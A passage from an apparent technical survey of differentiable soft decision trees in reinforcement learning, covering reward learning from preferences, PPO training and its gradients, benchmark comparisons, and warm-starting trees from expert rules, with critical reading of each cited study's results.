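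Little published work covers soft trees that choose actions in Atari games. One example is Deproost's 2021 master's thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, *Dromen computers over neurale bomen?* ("Do computers dream of neural trees?"), supervised by Nowé and Coppens. It describes distilling a teacher network into trees whose nodes are small networks, and using them to play simple Atari games. Growing the tree during training gave smaller models, which Deproost says let the agent learn faster and better. Deproost also takes the agent's behaviour around the ghosts in games like Pac-Man as a clear sign that it is aware of danger. The behaviour is not enough to show this, because a tree that copies a competent teacher will avoid ghosts whether or not anyone can find the ghosts in its filters.

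Kalra and Brown (2023) wrote in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* that earlier soft-tree policies had used only low-dimensional, non-visual inputs. The CarRacing trees of Dahlin and colleagues are an exception, but they failed. Yang's MiniPacman is not an Atari game. Other work on readable policies has dropped soft gates. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fits oblique trees with yes-or-no tests to DQN and PPO teachers and turns the trees into programs that people can edit.

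### Trees that learn the reward

Kalra and Brown applied soft trees to Atari pixels as reward functions, not policies. Each tree takes a state and estimates how good it is. A separate agent, whose policy is an ordinary neural network, then trains on these estimates instead of the game's score. Reading such a tree can reveal what the agent is rewarded for, but not how it chooses its actions.

The tree learns from pairs of recorded trajectories, each with a label for the better one. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the total rewards that the tree assigns to trajectories $i$ and $j$, the model's probability that $j$ is the better one is

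$$\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

and gradient descent raises this probability for the trajectories that the labels favour.

Kalra and Brown's CartPole experiment is the best test of a heat map here, because the reward tree took only two inputs, the cart's position and the pole's angle. A heat map can therefore show a gate's value for every possible state, including its threshold and not just its weights. The tree had three gates, and they trained it on random play, in which the pole nearly always falls long before the cart leaves the track. The heat maps showed that the gates relied mostly on the angle and that none of them marked the ends of the track, although the labels penalised leaving it.

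Kalra and Brown tested for the failure that this reading predicts. From the usual starting positions, agents trained on the tree's reward averaged 190.9 out of 200 when the reward mixed all the leaves, and 200 when it came from the most probable leaf. When the cart started at the edge of the track, those averages fell to 8.8 and 7.7, while agents trained on the true reward averaged 172.0. Agents trained on a neural-network reward function failed in the same way, averaging 20.7, but nobody could have predicted that failure by inspecting the network's weights.

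Kalra and Brown next used grids in which every square shows a handwritten digit and the digit's value is the reward. They drew each heat map by switching single pixels of a blank image on and off and recording the change in the gate. For the digits 0 to 3, a tree with three gates was easy to follow. The root separated 1 and 2 from 0 and 3, and one of the gates below it used the vertical stroke in the middle to distinguish 1 from 2. These digits are centred in their images, so the filters don't need to handle moving objects. For the digits 0 to 9, agents trained on a depth-4 tree's mixed reward reached 97.3% of the best possible return, close to the 97.7% reached with a neural network. However, Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how the tree sorted its inputs.

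For Breakout and Beam Rider, a game about shooting enemy ships, Kalra and Brown used the stacks of four frames and gave each gate a small convolutional layer, which applies the same filter across the whole image. This helps with moving objects, but a gate no longer has one weight per pixel to show in a heat map. They cited earlier mixed results with heat maps on Atari and used traces instead. A trace sorts recorded states by a gate's probability of going left, and they displayed the first and last state for each node.

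They trained agents on each reward for 10 million steps, with ten random seeds, and compared them with agents trained on T-REX, a reward function built from a deep convolutional network. The table gives game scores as interquartile means, each the average of the middle half of the results.

| Source of the reward | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, all leaves mixed | 12.8 | 94.9 |
| Tree, most probable leaf | 16.6 | 64.1 |
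| Tree with balance penalty, all leaves mixed | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| Tree with balance penalty, most probable leaf | 15.0 | 7.6 |
| T-REX | 48.9 | 254.9 |

The balance penalty, like the one used in distillation, was added because no state ever reached some of the leaves. It helped in Breakout and hurt in Beam Rider. The best tree for each game mixed all its leaves, the less readable option, and still reached only about 60% of T-REX's score in Breakout and 37% in Beam Rider. In Breakout, the best tree had a higher plain mean than T-REX (83.5 against 58.3), but its standard deviation was 130.9, so a few very good runs probably raised its mean.

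The traces were more useful than the scores. In Breakout, the states ranged from many missing bricks at one end of the root's trace to few at the other. Kalra and Brown found no sign that the tree detected the ball hitting a brick, which is what earns points. In Beam Rider, one gate gave a high reward to states where a shot was about to hit an enemy, and zero reward to states where it had just hit. A yellow flash marks a destroyed enemy, but the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently failed to distinguish the two. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing.

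Agents trained on T-REX did the same, so the preference data was probably more at fault than the tree. The tree's advantage was that Kalra and Brown could spot the problem before training an agent for 10 million steps. Still, they based these diagnoses on the two most extreme states at each node, so they could easily have missed a gate that also responded to something else.

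## Training a soft tree directly by reinforcement learning

Soft trees can also learn from reward, without a teacher. Silva and colleagues trained them this way on four tasks and compared them with neural networks. They also used a very small problem to analyse whether Q-learning or a policy gradient suits a soft tree better.

### The training loop

The soft tree is the actor, and PPO updates it in rounds:

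1. Let the tree act for a fixed number of steps. At each step, mix the leaf distributions by path probability and draw an action from the mixture.
2. Use the critic to estimate each action's advantage, which here means how much better the outcome was than the critic expected in that state.
3. Adjust all the gates and leaves to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in several passes over the recorded steps.
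4. Fit the critic to the returns, discard the recorded steps and start again.

Yang's successful CartPole run had 60 rounds of 1,024 steps, with four passes over the data in each round.

In step 3, PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one. If $r$ is the ratio of the two and $A$ is the advantage, the quantity to maximize is the average of

$$\min\big(r\,A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

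where clip keeps $r$ between the two limits. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the tree pushed left with probability 0.54, with a positive advantage. Raising that probability beyond 0.594 then earns nothing more in this round.

The training loop is not specific to trees. *SkillTree* (2024), a method for long control tasks, likewise uses existing deep reinforcement learning algorithms to train both the gates and the leaves.

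### The gradient of a one-node tree

Recall the tree with one gate and two leaves, whose probability for some action is $f = g\,y_L + (1-g)\,y_R$. Its derivative with respect to the threshold is $-\alpha\,(y_L-y_R)\,g(1-g)$. If the gate tests a single feature $x$, so that $g = \sigma(\alpha(wx-\varphi))$, the chain rule gives the other derivatives in the same way:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_L} = g, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_R} = 1-g$$

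$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} = (y_L-y_R)\,g(1-g)\,\alpha x$$

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha} = (y_L-y_R)\,g(1-g)\,(wx-\varphi)$$

All three derivatives for the gate are proportional to $g(1-g)$ and to the difference between the leaves, and a small value of either can stop the gate from learning. The factor $g(1-g)$ falls from 0.25 for an evenly split input to 0.0099 at a gate of 0.99. With a steepness of 1 and leaves at 0.9 and 0.1, this reduces the size of the threshold's derivative from 0.2 to 0.0079. With leaves at 0.51 and 0.49, the size is only 0.005 even for an evenly split input.

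When a new tree's leaves all start near 50/50, its gates barely change until the leaves diverge. The leaves can diverge because their own derivatives, $g$ and $1-g$, don't depend on how much the leaves differ.

A policy gradient uses the derivative of $\log f$, which is the derivative of $f$ divided by $f$, so a small derivative of $f$ can still produce a large update. Suppose the gate is 0.99 and the leaves give an action the probabilities 0.01 and 0.99. The agent takes this action in only about 2% of visits to the state, but when it does, the derivative of $\log f$ with respect to the threshold is 0.49 times the steepness. For the usual action, it is about −0.01 times the steepness. A nearly closed gate therefore learns from rare, large and noisy updates, and PPO's clipping limits how far each one can move the policy.

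In a deeper tree, the outputs of the two subtrees below the gate replace the two leaves, and every derivative has an extra factor, the probability of reaching the gate. If all gates start at 0.5, a gate with four others above it gets a sixteenth of the gradient it would get at the root.

### Q-learning and policy gradients on four states

Silva and colleagues compared Q-learning with a policy gradient on a problem small enough to work out numerically. The problem has four states in a row, and the agent can move one place left or right. States 2 and 3 each give a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches state 1 or 4. The best policy is to move back and forth between states 2 and 3, going right from state 2 and left from state 3.

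The tree has one gate, which compares the state's number with a threshold. Every threshold between 2 and 3 would give the same policy in a crisp tree, but in a soft tree the exact position matters. With a steepness of 10 and leaves that give the better action a probability of 0.99, a threshold of 2.5 leads to the wrong action 1.7% of the time, averaged over the two states, and a threshold of 2.9 does so 14% of the time. By symmetry, 2.5 is the best value.

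Silva and colleagues set the leaves to the values they should have under the best policy and asked where each method would move the threshold. For one step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, Q-learning changes it in proportion to

$$\Big(r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial\varphi}$$

and the policy gradient changes it in proportion to

$$A_t\,\frac{\partial \log\pi(a\mid s)}{\partial\varphi}$$

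Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $A_t$ is the discounted reward the agent collected from step $t$ on. Silva and colleagues added up these changes over an episode for a range of thresholds and looked for thresholds where the total was zero, since training can settle there.

Q-learning had five such points, only one of them at 2.5. The policy gradient had one, at about 2.465 for episodes that start in state 2 and about 2.535 for episodes that start in state 3, which average 2.5. The small offset is harmless because the tree still favours the right action in both states.

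The difference probably comes from the factor that multiplies the derivative. In the policy gradient, this factor is the reward the agent received, while in Q-learning it is a mismatch between the tree's own estimates, which also change when the threshold moves. Over an episode, the mismatches can cancel out at a threshold that gives a poor policy.

This example shows that Q-learning can fail to find the right threshold even when the leaves are right, but it's weak evidence for a general rule. If the update changes sign at each of the five zeros, at most three can trap the threshold, because points that attract it alternate with points that repel it. The leaves also stayed fixed, whereas in real training they change together with the gates, which could remove some traps and create others. The policy gradient in the analysis had no critic and no clipping, so it wasn't PPO. Silva and colleagues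 then trained all their agents on the larger tasks with PPO, which leaves open whether Q-learning would have done worse there.

### Soft trees and networks on four tasks

Two of the four tasks, CartPole and Lunar Lander, are standard. CartPole episodes here last up to 500 steps. In Lunar Lander, the policy must land a spacecraft gently on a pad. It receives eight numbers about the spacecraft's position and motion and chooses among four actions.

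The other two involve several agents, each controlled by its own copy of the same policy. In wildfire tracking, two drones try to stay close to two fires that spread across a map of 500 by 500 squares. Each drone receives its north and west distances to each fire and an indication of which fire it is closer to. Its reward is the negative distance to the fires. In the Zerglings task, a small game within StarCraft II, three units have three minutes to find and defeat as many enemies as possible. Silva and colleagues reduced the game's screen to 37 numbers and its controls to ten actions.

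The table gives average returns. A rule list is a lopsided kind of tree, described below.

| Task | Soft tree | Soft rule list | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Lunar Lander | 97.9 ± 10.5 | 84.5 ± 13.6 | 87.7 ± 21.3 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 ± 3.8 | −32.3 ± 4.8 | −86.7 ± 9.0 |
| Zerglings | 6.6 ± 1.1 | 11.3 ± 1.4 | 6.6 ± 1.2 |

On these figures, the soft tree matches or beats the network on every task. The figures are for the soft trees as trained; the crisp version of the Lunar Lander tree scored −88. Silva and colleagues ran five seeds (random starting points) on CartPole and Lunar Lander, and do not say how many they ran on the other two tasks.

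Each entry is also the highest average return among several architectures. Silva and colleagues tried trees with 2 to 32 leaves, rule lists with 1 to 32 rules and networks with 0 to 32 hidden layers. Picking the highest of several noisy averages tends to inflate every entry slightly. With five seeds, a lead of 10 points on Lunar Lander may be due to chance.

The networks are a bigger problem because their hidden layers were only as wide as the input. A Lunar Lander network had eight units per layer, and a wildfire network had six. On CartPole and Lunar Lander, the best network had no hidden layer at all, which makes it a linear model. Silva and colleagues concluded that networks work only with a small range of architectures and that trees are more robust. That may be true of depth, but they didn't vary the width, and eight layers of six units each is an odd choice for wildfire tracking. The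 comparison shows that soft trees can beat small, narrow networks, but not that they match the networks people normally use.

CartPole can't distinguish the two. The best soft tree on CartPole had two leaves, so it made a single oblique test. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) cites a known solution of this kind, which pushes right if three times the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is above zero.

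### The gap on Lunar Lander

Both 97.9 and 87.7 are far below 200, the return at which Lunar Lander counts as solved. The network was much stronger in a later comparison by Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. They tuned soft trees and networks separately for each task, with 60 trials each, then trained each five times for a million steps. They used both PPO and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), an older policy-gradient method without clipping.

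| Task | Soft tree, PPO | Network, PPO | Soft tree, A2C | Network, A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −72 | −85 | −78 |
| Lunar Lander | −124 | 241 | −159 | 208 |
| MountainCar, continuous | −4 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −191 | −201 | −202 |

The network solved Lunar Lander under both methods, and the soft tree failed badly under both. The soft tree nearly matched the network on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, and on Pendulum when trained with A2C. In the continuous version of MountainCar, a car that never reaches the hilltop gets no reward and is still penalized for the fuel it uses, so the soft trees' return of −4 suggests that they hardly ever reached it.

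Soft trees did better in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the state consists of categories such as "wall" or "lava". They scored within 0.005 of the network in three of five tasks, well above it in one (0.953 against 0.760) and below it in another (0.839 against 0.951).

It's unclear why Marton and colleagues scored −124 on Lunar Lander when Silva and colleagues scored 97.9. Marton and colleagues used a deeper tree. They also replaced the sigmoid with a similar function that can reach exactly 0 and 1, which they expected to improve the gradients.

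Size doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Their tuned Lunar Lander tree had a depth of 8 and about 3,300 parameters, not far below the roughly 4,900 in their tuned network of three 46-unit layers. Imitation provides better evidence. Ding and colleagues trained soft trees to copy a hand-written Lunar Lander policy. Their depth-5 trees, with 407 parameters, averaged 191, and depths 6 and 7 were barely better. Silva and colleagues' best tree, also of depth 5, averaged 97.9 when trained on reward. The comparison is rough because the imitation scores varied by about 140 points around the mean, but a tree of this size can apparently express a much better policy than direct training found.

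Ding and colleagues also trained soft trees with PPO, with three runs per setting. They report the results as learning curves, in which networks with at least six times as many parameters sometimes learned faster than the trees. They recommend pairs of soft trees rather than single ones, with the first tree computing new features for the second.

### How deep, and in what shape

Results on the effect of depth conflict. Silva and colleagues found that extra depth made little difference on CartPole and Lunar Lander and saw no clear trend on the other two tasks. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, deeper soft trees generally learned faster and often finished with higher returns. Marton and colleagues tuned depth between 4 and 8 and selected 6, 7 or 8 in all ten tasks. For CartPole they selected 7, which gives a tree with 127 gates, although one gate can solve the task. Tuning for return alone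 does not favor small trees, so anyone who wants a readable tree should set the depth limit first and accept the resulting return.

A rule list restricts the shape instead. The left branch of every gate leads straight to a leaf, and only the right branch continues to another gate. A crisp rule list reads as "if this, do A; otherwise, if that, do B", and so on. In the differentiable version, the output at rule $k$ is

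$$T_k(x) = g_k(x)\,y_k + \big(1-g_k(x)\big)\,T_{k+1}(x)$$

and the probability that rule $k$ decides the action is

$$P_k(x) = g_k(x)\prod_{j<k}\big(1-g_j(x)\big)$$

A list with 16 rules has 16 gates and 17 leaves, and PPO trains it exactly like a balanced tree.

The last rules in a rule list get very little gradient. If all gates start at 0.5, an input reaches the sixteenth rule with a probability of about 0.00003, compared with 0.06 for each of the lowest gates in a balanced tree with 32 leaves. This may be why many rules in Silva and colleagues' 16-rule Lunar Lander list were unreachable after they made it crisp.

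The rule list nevertheless had the best result on the Zerglings task, 11.3 compared with 6.6 for the balanced tree. Silva and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a list suits a policy with one usual action and a few exceptions, and their agents attacked most of the time.

### Steepness, input scale and learning rate

The product $\alpha g(1-g)$ scales the threshold's derivative. For an input 0.1 above the threshold, it is 0.25 at a steepness of 1, 1.97 at 10 and 0.005 at 100. A moderate steepness is best for this input, but the right value depends on how far typical inputs lie from the threshold.

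Marton and colleagues tuned the temperature, which is one divided by the steepness, over values from 0.01 to 1. The selected value was 1, the softest available, in eight of the ten tasks. Training on reward therefore seems to favour soft gates, which is a problem if the final tree needs to be crisp.

Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, start soft and sharpen the gates on a schedule. (This is David Yang, not the author of the CartPole and MiniPacman study.) They train a soft tree as the actor of an agent that plans bridge repairs. At stage $s$ of $S$, the temperature is

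$$T(s) = T_0\left(\frac{T_{\min}}{T_0}\right)^{s/S}$$

If the temperature falls from 1 to 0.01, the steepness of the gates is 1 at the start, 10 halfway through and 100 at the end. The gates get useful gradients early on, when they still need large corrections. Such corrections become difficult once the gates are steep, so lowering the temperature too fast could leave training stuck with a poor tree.

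The scale of the inputs has the same effect as steepness. If a gate with a steepness of 1 multiplies a raw distance of 300 by a weight of 0.05, the sum is 15 and $g(1-g)$ is about 0.0000003. Ding and colleagues found that rescaling each feature by its mean and standard deviation sometimes changed the results significantly, especially in reinforcement learning. They computed these values from 3,000 episodes played by a policy that was already well trained, which wouldn't be available for a new task. The usual substitute is running averages collected during training.

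Silva and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each gradient step) of 0.01 on CartPole and Lunar Lander and 0.001 on the two larger tasks. For CartPole and Lunar Lander, Ding and colleagues later chose 0.0005, and Marton and colleagues settled on about 0.001 after tuning. Learning rates aren't fully comparable across optimizers, but 0.001 is a sensible place to start.

### Why the critic can stay a network

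Silva et al. don't describe their critic. Ding et al. and Marton et al., like Yang, use neural networks for theirs, at least in part because the finished agent doesn't need a critic.

The critic influences which tree training produces, but a plain policy gradient can still work with an inaccurate critic. Subtracting the critic's estimate leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the estimate depends only on the state, and a good estimate mainly makes the gradient less noisy. Using a larger network as the critic can reduce that noise without making the tree harder to read.

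Marton and colleagues tuned the type of critic, using either a network or a soft tree. They ended up with the network in all five control tasks and the soft tree in four of the five MiniGrid tasks, so a tree may be good enough where the states are categories. The choice of critic mattered more for crisp trees, the main subject of their paper. When they gave the actor and the critic the same architecture and settings, the average CartPole return fell from 500 to 136.

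## Starting the tree from prior knowledge

A soft tree that starts from random values learns slowly at first, because its gates barely change until its leaves differ. Someone who knows the task can often prevent this by supplying rules for the tree to start from. Many people who couldn't write down the best policy for landing a spacecraft could still give a few sensible rules, and these fit easily into a tree, with conditions in the gates and actions in the leaves. A warm start sets a policy's initial parameters from such rules, or from an existing policy, before reinforcement learning begins.

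### From a rule to a gate

Silva and Gombolay (2021), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, call their soft trees ProLoNets, short for propositional logic nets. (A first version appeared as *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2019).) An expert writes a tree of if-then rules, and a program converts it piece by piece:

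1. For each test, create a gate with a weight of 1 on the tested feature and 0 on all the others, and set the threshold to the expert's number.
2. For each action, create a leaf with a 1 for that action and a 0 for the others.
3. For each leaf, record which tests must be true and which false on the way to it.

PPO then trains the gates, the leaves and the steepness on reward, as it would for a tree with a random start.

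Their CartPole example is the rule "if the cart is right of centre, push left; otherwise, push right". Position is the first of the four features and the centre is at 0, so the gate gets $w = (1,0,0,0)$ and $\varphi = 0$. The leaves are $(1,0)$ for "push left" and $(0,1)$ for "push right". In the state $(2,1,0,3)$, with a steepness of 1, the gate is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, and the tree pushes left with probability 0.88. (The rule ignores the pole, so it illustrates the conversion better than it plays the game.)

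The soft tree therefore follows the expert's rule only loosely, especially when the cart is near the centre. Silva and Gombolay consider this useful because a less confident tree explores more. The initial steepness determines how closely the agent follows the expert's rule at the start of training.

The paper's description of the last step applies a softmax to the weighted sum of the leaves, but its worked example leaves the softmax out. With the softmax, the example's 0.88 becomes 0.68, and even a completely certain gate can't raise it above 0.73. With 44 actions, a leaf with a 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for every other action would give that choice a probability of only about 6%. Dropping the softmax or starting the leaves with much larger scores would fix this.

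### What the expert's rules added

Silva and Gombolay used hand-written rules for CartPole, Lunar Lander, the Zerglings task and a full game of StarCraft II against the built-in opponent. The rules were short, and the best Zerglings tree started with six gates and seven leaves.

They compared the warm-started tree with a randomly started one, with feedforward and recurrent networks, and with the rules on their own. Two other methods in the comparison also used the rules. LOKI trains a network to imitate the rules for a number of episodes and then switches to reinforcement learning. DJINN uses the expert's tree to lay out the connections of a network, but the network must learn the tests from scratch.

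The rules were hardly needed on CartPole and mattered most in the full game, where the agent receives 193 numbers and chooses among 44 actions. After 5,000 episodes, no other agent had won a game, even at the easiest setting. The table gives the share of games won.

| Opponent | Tree before training | Tree after training | All other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14% | 100% | 0% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
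| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

A random policy that never wins has little to learn from, so an agent that starts out winning one game in ten has a large advantage. Silva and Gombolay also checked each update in this game and undid any that lowered the agent's chances of winning.

One zero in the last column is puzzling because the "other agents" include the expert's rules on their own, yet a tree built from those rules won more than a tenth of its games before any training. The soft tree's randomness may have helped, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

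The networks on CartPole and Lunar Lander had one layer no wider than the input, so they were weak baselines, like those of Silva and colleagues. The randomly initialized tree is a better baseline because it differs from the warm-started tree only in its initial values.

### Starting from faulty rules

Silva and Gombolay tested how much the quality of the rules matters by flipping the signs of randomly chosen weights, thresholds and leaf values. They used rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, with a cap of twice the rate in each category. For instance, flipping the weight in the CartPole rule turns "right of centre" into "left of centre".

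The table gives cumulative reward in thousands. A CartPole episode earns at most 500, so each figure is a total over many episodes, and agents that learn early score higher.

| Starting point | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Zerglings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rules | 449 ± 15 | 86 ± 33 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| Expert's rules, no growth | 415 ± 27 | 49 ± 20 | 8.8 ± 1.5 |
| 5% flipped | 426 ± 30 | 50 ± 22 | 5.1 ± 1.1 |
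| 10% flipped | 369 ± 28 | 45 ± 22 | 5.9 ± 1.2 |
| 15% flipped | 424 ± 29 | 45 ± 22 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |
| Random values | 401 ± 26 | 55 ± 19 | −1.3 ± 0.6 |

On the Zerglings task, damaging the rules reduced the reward by between a third and just over half, but even the worst set of rules was far better than none. On CartPole there is no clear pattern. On Lunar Lander, all three damaged trees did slightly worse than the random one, so a few errors seem to have removed the whole benefit of the expert's rules, though the spreads are too wide to be sure. Silva and Gombolay call the method robust to poor rules on CartPole and Lunar Lander, which is true in the sense that performance didn't collapse on either task.

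Most of each damaged tree was still correct. The experiment says little about an expert who misunderstands the task from the root down.

### Growing past the expert's tree

An expert who writes three rules gives the agent three gates, and the best policy may need more. ProLoNets can therefore grow. The agent keeps two copies of the tree: a shallow one that chooses the actions, and a deeper one in which a random gate with two random leaves replaces every leaf. Both copies learn from each episode. The agent then compares each shallow leaf $\ell$ with the two leaves, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, that replace it in the deeper copy, and grows the shallow tree at that point if

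$$H(\ell) > H(\ell_1) + H(\ell_2) + \varepsilon$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of a leaf's action probabilities, which is zero for a leaf that always picks the same action and highest for one that picks every action with equal probability. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets how large the difference must be. When the shallow tree grows, it takes the trained gate and leaves from the deeper copy, and the deeper copy gets a new, randomly initialized level below them.

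In the paper's CartPole example, leaves at 90/10 and 10/90 replace a leaf at 50/50. The old leaf's entropy is 0.693 and the new leaves' entropies total 0.650 (0.325 each), so the leaf splits only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.04. New leaves at 85/15 and 15/85 would fail the test. The rule is therefore strict with two actions, and it depends only on how decisive the leaves are, so a pair of confidently wrong leaves would pass.

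Silva and Gombolay say that growth doubled the reward on Lunar Lander. In their table, the ratio is closer to 1.8 and the spreads overlap. Growth made no difference on the Zerglings task.

### Rules from untrained people

The researchers themselves were the experts in those experiments. For a more realistic test, Silva and Gombolay recruited 15 people, mostly computer science students, for the wildfire-tracking task. They saw the task, talked through a strategy and built a tree from a menu of ready-made checks, such as whether a fire lies to the west. The session took about 45 minutes.

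Before training, the participants' trees had a median score of −23, against −87 for random trees (closer to zero is better). After training, the medians were −7.9 and −52. The participants' untrained trees thus had a better median score than the fully trained random trees, which strongly supports starting from prior knowledge on this task.

Part of the credit belongs to the menu's designers, who had already worked out which checks were worth offering. The scores of the participants' trained trees also varied a good deal. The middle half spanned 29 points, and no score can exceed zero, so about a quarter of the trees must have ended at −29 or below, which is worse than the median participant's tree before training.

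*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) instead lets people describe a policy in ordinary language. A neural network translates the description into a tree, which sets the starting values of a soft tree, and PPO then improves the soft tree. The journal version is *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2023).

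To train the translator, they paid online workers to build a tree of depth 2 to 4 from a fixed list of tests and actions and then to describe it in their own words. They kept 200 pairs for each of two tasks. In the taxi task, a driver decides where to find passengers, given the traffic and the waiting times. In the highway task, a car overtakes others without crashing. The descriptions averaged 81 and 92 words. They expanded the two sets to 978 and 998 examples by swapping in synonyms and translating the text into another language and back.

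The translator reproduced the whole tree exactly for 87.0% of taxi descriptions and 80.7% of highway descriptions. A simpler network reached 86.4% and 79.6%, so the translator's design matters little. An exact match is a strict standard, since a tree with one wrong node may still be a sensible policy. But the task was made easier because the translator chose from only about 20 possible tests and actions, and the workers wrote their descriptions while their finished trees were fresh in their minds. Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge that free descriptions could be harder to translate.

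The evidence that these trees help reinforcement learning is weaker. Tambwekar and colleagues trained 15 to 25 of them per task and plotted only the best one against a random soft tree and a neural network. It started and finished higher than both, but the best of 20 attempts should look good against baselines that weren't selected the same way. How much a typical description helps remains unknown.

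A language model could also replace the expert. In *RL-LLM-DT* (2024), it supplies the prior knowledge and writes the decision tree as Python code. The program's tests are yes-or-no, so gradient descent couldn't refine it directly, but the ProLoNet conversion would work on its rules just as it does on a person's.

### Starting from a distilled tree

When nobody can state good rules, a trained network can provide them. In *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) first train a large network on reward and use CART to distil it into a small tree. They then copy that tree's splits and leaves into a differentiable tree, which they train further on reward with a variant of PPO.

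Unlike ProLoNets, their trees keep every split a crisp test on one feature throughout training and output continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. Each leaf therefore holds a weighted sum of all the features instead of a fixed action. This makes a tiny tree far more capable, so these Lunar Lander scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

The noisy version of Lunar Lander adds wind, turbulence and small random errors in the agent's actions. The table gives average returns and standard errors over three seeds.

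| Policy | Lane keeping | Lunar Lander | Noisy Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled tree | 191.3 ± 1.5 | 275.3 ± 3.5 | 125.1 ± 8.7 |
| Tree trained from scratch | 193.7 ± 1.2 | 287.8 ± 0.9 | 247.5 ± 3.5 |
| Warm-started tree | 195.4 ± 1.0 | 298.2 ± 0.8 | 258.7 ± 3.3 |
| Small network | 185.3 ± 2.9 | 293.8 ± 2.3 | 272.1 ± 7.2 |

On a fourth task, balancing a pendulum, every policy in the table got the full score. In the noisy task, imitation alone produced a poor tree, although its teacher averaged 269.6. The drift problem described earlier may explain this, because wind pushes the lander into states where the tree's small errors matter, but Hirota and colleagues didn't test this. Further training on reward more than doubled the tree's score.

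Compared with training from scratch, the warm start gained 11 points in the noisy task. Some of this may come from size. The warm-started trees averaged 171 parameters and the others 75. Working back from those averages, the trees trained from scratch ended with two, two and four leaves, and the warm-started ones with four, five and six. (That is odd, since Hirota and colleagues capped the distilled tree at four leaves and say they switched off growth for warm-started trees in this task.)

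The comparison is cleaner on ordinary Lunar Lander, where both kinds of tree had 50 parameters in every run and the warm-started trees were still 10 points ahead. So the starting values seem to help modestly, though the comparison doesn't count the training the teacher needed.

### Adding and pruning leaves

Hirota and colleagues also change the shape of the tree during training. They add a leaf when returns are low and the policy has stopped becoming more responsive to the state. To measure responsiveness, they estimate the mutual information between states and actions, which is zero for an agent that behaves the same way everywhere. If its average change falls below a set limit, they split the leaf

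$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p(\ell\mid s)}{\text{Var}\big[(a-\mu_\ell)\,A\big]}\right]$$

where $p(\ell\mid s)$ is the probability of reaching the leaf, $\mu_\ell$ is its output, $a$ is the action taken and $A$ is the advantage. The formula picks out a leaf that handles many states and treats them all much alike.

A gate with random parameters replaces that leaf, with a copy of the old leaf on each side. The copies are identical, so the split doesn't change the policy at first. Afterwards the copies receive different states and can diverge. A ProLoNet instead tries out new leaves in a second tree and uses them only if they prove useful, which takes more computation.

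Hirota and colleagues prune the tree by counting the visits to each leaf, removing a leaf with too few, and replacing the gate above it with its sibling. They always keep at least two leaves. Like POETREE's pruning, this could remove a branch that is rarely used but important.

On lane keeping and ordinary Lunar Lander, the number of leaves tended to rise early and fall later. Hirota and colleagues believe theirs is the first method to both deepen and prune such a tree during training. POETREE did both earlier, but with recorded data and in separate stages. Hirota and colleagues set the limits for each task by hand and didn't run the same trees with a fixed shape, so it isn't clear how much the restructuring contributes to the returns.

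### Trees that show the next ten actions

Hirota and colleagues mainly wanted a tree that displays a short plan. At every step, each leaf outputs ten actions, called an action chunk. In one version, the agent carries out only the first action, and the other nine are trained to predict what it will do next. In another, the agent averages the actions for the current step from the last ten chunks, giving recent chunks more weight.

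Warm starts helped most here. In noisy Lunar Lander, starting from a distilled tree instead of from scratch raised the averaging version's score from 160.8 to 258.4 and the predicting version's from 229.2 to 246.2. The drawback is that the trees grew to between 440 and 573 parameters, because ten actions need ten times as many leaf parameters as one.

The plans can help predict crashes. In one test, Hirota and colleagues ran the planned actions through a model of the lander to see whether it would crash. This method predicted 15 of 17 crashes, about seven steps ahead, but also raised 29 false alarms in 79 safe landings.

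### Do the rules survive training?

Training a ProLoNet can change the expert's rules, because nothing constrains the weights to stay where the expert set them. The gradient for each weight in a gate is proportional to the value of its feature, even if the expert set that weight to zero. Consider a gate that initially tests only the cart's position. In the CartPole state $(2,1,0,3)$, a plain gradient step moves its weight on angular velocity one and a half times as far as its weight on position. After that single update, the gate tests three features. It may stay close to the original rule for a long time, but confirming that requires inspecting the weights.

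Rewards can't show whether the starting rules survive training, since they may rise either way. The Zerglings task gives an indirect hint that the rules do survive. Flipping a few signs in them lowered cumulative reward a lot, and it should have had little effect if training quickly overwrote them. But cumulative reward includes the early episodes, so a slow start might account for the drop.

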